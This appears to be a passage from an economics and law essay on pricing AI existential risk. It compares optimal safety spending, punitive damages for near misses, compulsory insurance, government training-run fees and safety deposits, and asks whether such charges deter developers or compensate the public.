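Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, worked out what society should spend to make the danger smaller. He starts from the same $100,000 a person, and then asks how much safety the money would buy. If society spends x, the remaining risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. It is then best to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

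That result assumes people care only about themselves. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent. It falls to 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. As a rough check, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent.

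In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on prevention, without appealing to the distant future.

Compensating people for a risk can be expensive even when no spending on prevention is worthwhile. In Jones's model, if the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other assumptions stay the same, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, but compensating Americans for it would cost $3.4 trillion. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, spending on prevention is wasted, but people are in just as much danger and have just as strong a claim to payment.

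### How disagreement about the risk moves the price

The price also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12 per cent when the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

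A catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so these probabilities are not chances of extinction. If the catastrophe killed exactly a million people, spread evenly over the world, a 21.5 per cent chance of it would give each person about a 1-in-38,000 risk of death. Compensating Americans for that risk would cost about $260 a person, or $89 billion in total. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the same probability would bring the cost to more than $2 million a person by the straight-line method, about 8,200 times as much.

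Forecasts about narrower events vary widely too. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills at least 800 million people. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the price per American would be $100 to $3,500. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At those odds, the price would be $500,000 or $1 million. Some of the gap between $100 and $1 million reflects different events and deadlines, but much of it reflects disagreement about the risk.

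More surveys may not settle this. The experts on the Delphi panel agreed fairly well on typical harms but disagreed sharply about catastrophes, which matter most for the price. They were not trained forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that experts tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

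Full compensation depends on the recipient's own judgement of the risk, so a pessimist could reasonably ask for a thousand times as much as an optimist. But a government that charges developers has to choose a single figure.

### Damages for near misses

The panel rated governments and the developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the wider public as most exposed to them. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that nobody could enforce an award of damages after a large enough catastrophe.

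Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts impose the liability before a catastrophe, through punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion, for an average cost of $1 billion, and a 1-in-100 chance of a survivable accident of the same kind. The court would have to add $100 billion to the ordinary damages for that accident for the developer to pay $1 billion on average for the catastrophic risk.

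Few companies could pay that, so Weil also wants developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The punitive damages would normally go to the people who sued over the accident, though some American states take a share. A few plaintiffs might become extremely rich while everyone else who had been in danger got nothing.

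The proposal depends on there being some warning before a catastrophe. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for a risk that is unlikely to produce a near miss first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making the large one less likely. He proposes basing the damages on how closely preventing the small harm is tied to preventing the large one, which a court would find very hard to estimate.

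In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that such damages may be unconstitutional in the United States. He also suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes the developer pay every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying the nuclear industry's liability rules. Developers would be liable for AI disasters even if they had been careful, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. He thinks the most successful developers may be the ones who most underestimate the danger, and a premium would show them an outsider's estimate of it.

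The insurer keeps the premium unless there is a claim. Insurance pays victims of a covered disaster afterwards and pays nothing to people who were merely in danger, though they may benefit from a safer industry. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and press operators to follow their advice, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI insurers could do something similar. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that covers only catastrophes. Otherwise insurance could make developers more careless, because somebody else would bear their losses.

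The premium reflects only the losses the insurer has to cover. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. Insurance against a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion loss would cost about $200 million, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Paying every American for a 1-in-1,000 chance of death would cost $3.4 trillion.

Extinction is also a poor fit for private insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists traditional requirements for insurance, such as random losses, a probability and severity that can be assessed, and a limited maximum loss. Insurers are struggling even with ordinary AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under policies that were written for other purposes and don't price it in, and that insurers have begun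 to exclude it. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one fault could lead to many claims at once.

According to the report, insurers could provide billions in cover by 2030 if they cooperate, but the worst risks will need special institutions and government support. The report's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would gain from a larger market.

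### Government cover and safety deposits

Trout proposes that the government insure dangers that private insurers cannot cover and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on risk estimates from a survey of experts. Because these experts would include the developers themselves, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, to encourage honesty. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Fees for nuclear cover in the United States depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

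A fee based on the value of a statistical life would be large even for tiny risks. For a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $3.4 billion counting only American lives, or $14 billion for the whole world after adjusting for income. At a 1 per cent risk, the fee would be 10,000 times higher and would amount to a ban.

Trout would spend the money on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. If four developers gave $1 million each, the standard formula would bring the total to $16 million, but if a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The public would not be paid directly, but the research should reduce the danger they face.

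A deposit could deter unsafe releases more directly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build AI that can do any mental task a person can. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, and each assumes that the other will go ahead anyway, so the size of the disaster gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money with an independent custodian before release. A developer would lose the deposit if it released a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

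Suppose the system costs $100 billion to build and has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. In Tan's model, the leader releases it once the prize is worth $111 billion, however bad a disaster would be. A $1 trillion deposit raises that threshold to $222 billion. If a disaster would cost each of the two rivals $10 trillion, releasing the system is worthwhile for them jointly only when the prize exceeds $2.3 trillion. Raising the leader's threshold to that level would take a $20 trillion deposit.

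Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still help. In the equations, a competitor loses its deposit only if its system proves unsafe, but under the rule he describes, it would lose the deposit whenever the system lacks a certificate, so the equations also understate the rule's effect. The larger problem is that a government can hardly collect a deposit from a foreign rival. If only one competitor had to post it, the other might win the race.

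| Charge | Who pays | When | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The developer or its insurer | After a near miss | The people who sued, and sometimes the state |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer | Every year | The insurer, then victims if there is a covered disaster |
| Government cover | The developer | At each large training run | Safety researchers, through the government |
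| Safety deposit | The developer | Before release, and lost if the release is uncertified | Whoever the law names, such as a treasury or a safety fund |

### Charges that deter and payments that compensate

None of these charges sends money to everyone at risk. They can still do what economists want a pollution tax to do, which is to make the polluter take the damage into account. A $3.4 billion fee discourages a reckless training run equally whether the Treasury keeps the money or distributes it to the people at risk.

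Public dividends have the opposite weakness. If every AI company gives 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund, careful and careless companies give up the same proportion. People receive something for the danger, but no developer can save money by reducing it. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. This has a similar limit, because it would discourage developers from using more chips but not from using them carelessly.

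Trout and Weil care mainly about deterrence, which is reasonable because people would rather live than receive $100,000. But a politician who cites an insurance requirement as proof that the public has been paid for AI risk is confusing deterrence with compensation. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) make a similar distinction between the possible aims of an AI tax. It can discourage harmful activity, share gains and losses more fairly, or pay for regulators, and they argue that each tax should suit its purpose.

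A single charge could serve both purposes if the government based it on each developer's risk and divided the proceeds equally. For a one-in-a-million risk, the $3.4 billion fee would give each American $10, which is the value of the risk under the straight-line method. But that money could not also fund safety research, and people abroad would face the danger without receiving the $10. For risks anywhere near 1 per cent, no developer could pay the fee, so there would be no proceeds to distribute.

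### Whether a price becomes a licence

Railton complained that compensation without consent is only a price for doing as one likes, and the same objection applies to a fee for AI risk. A developer that has paid $3.4 billion may feel entitled to take the risk, and the public may start to regard it as an ordinary business expense. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini saw a similar effect when they arranged for Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy, and they kept coming late after the fines ended.

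The fine was small, though, and a large enough one would presumably have brought the parents back on time. An AI fee would have the same flaw if the government set it far below the value of the risk. The government probably would, because estimates of that value vary widely and developers would lobby hard for the lower ones.

Supporters can also reply that even a low charge would not give developers any new permission, because they are already allowed to impose the risk and pay almost nothing for it. A company may have to compensate a family if its chatbot contributes to a death, but it owes nothing for imposing a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

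This reply is convincing only if the charge does not replace a stricter rule. A legislature that relied on billions in fees might be slow to forbid the training runs that produced them. But it can use both charges and prohibitions, just as the law requires drivers to carry insurance and also forbids drunk driving.
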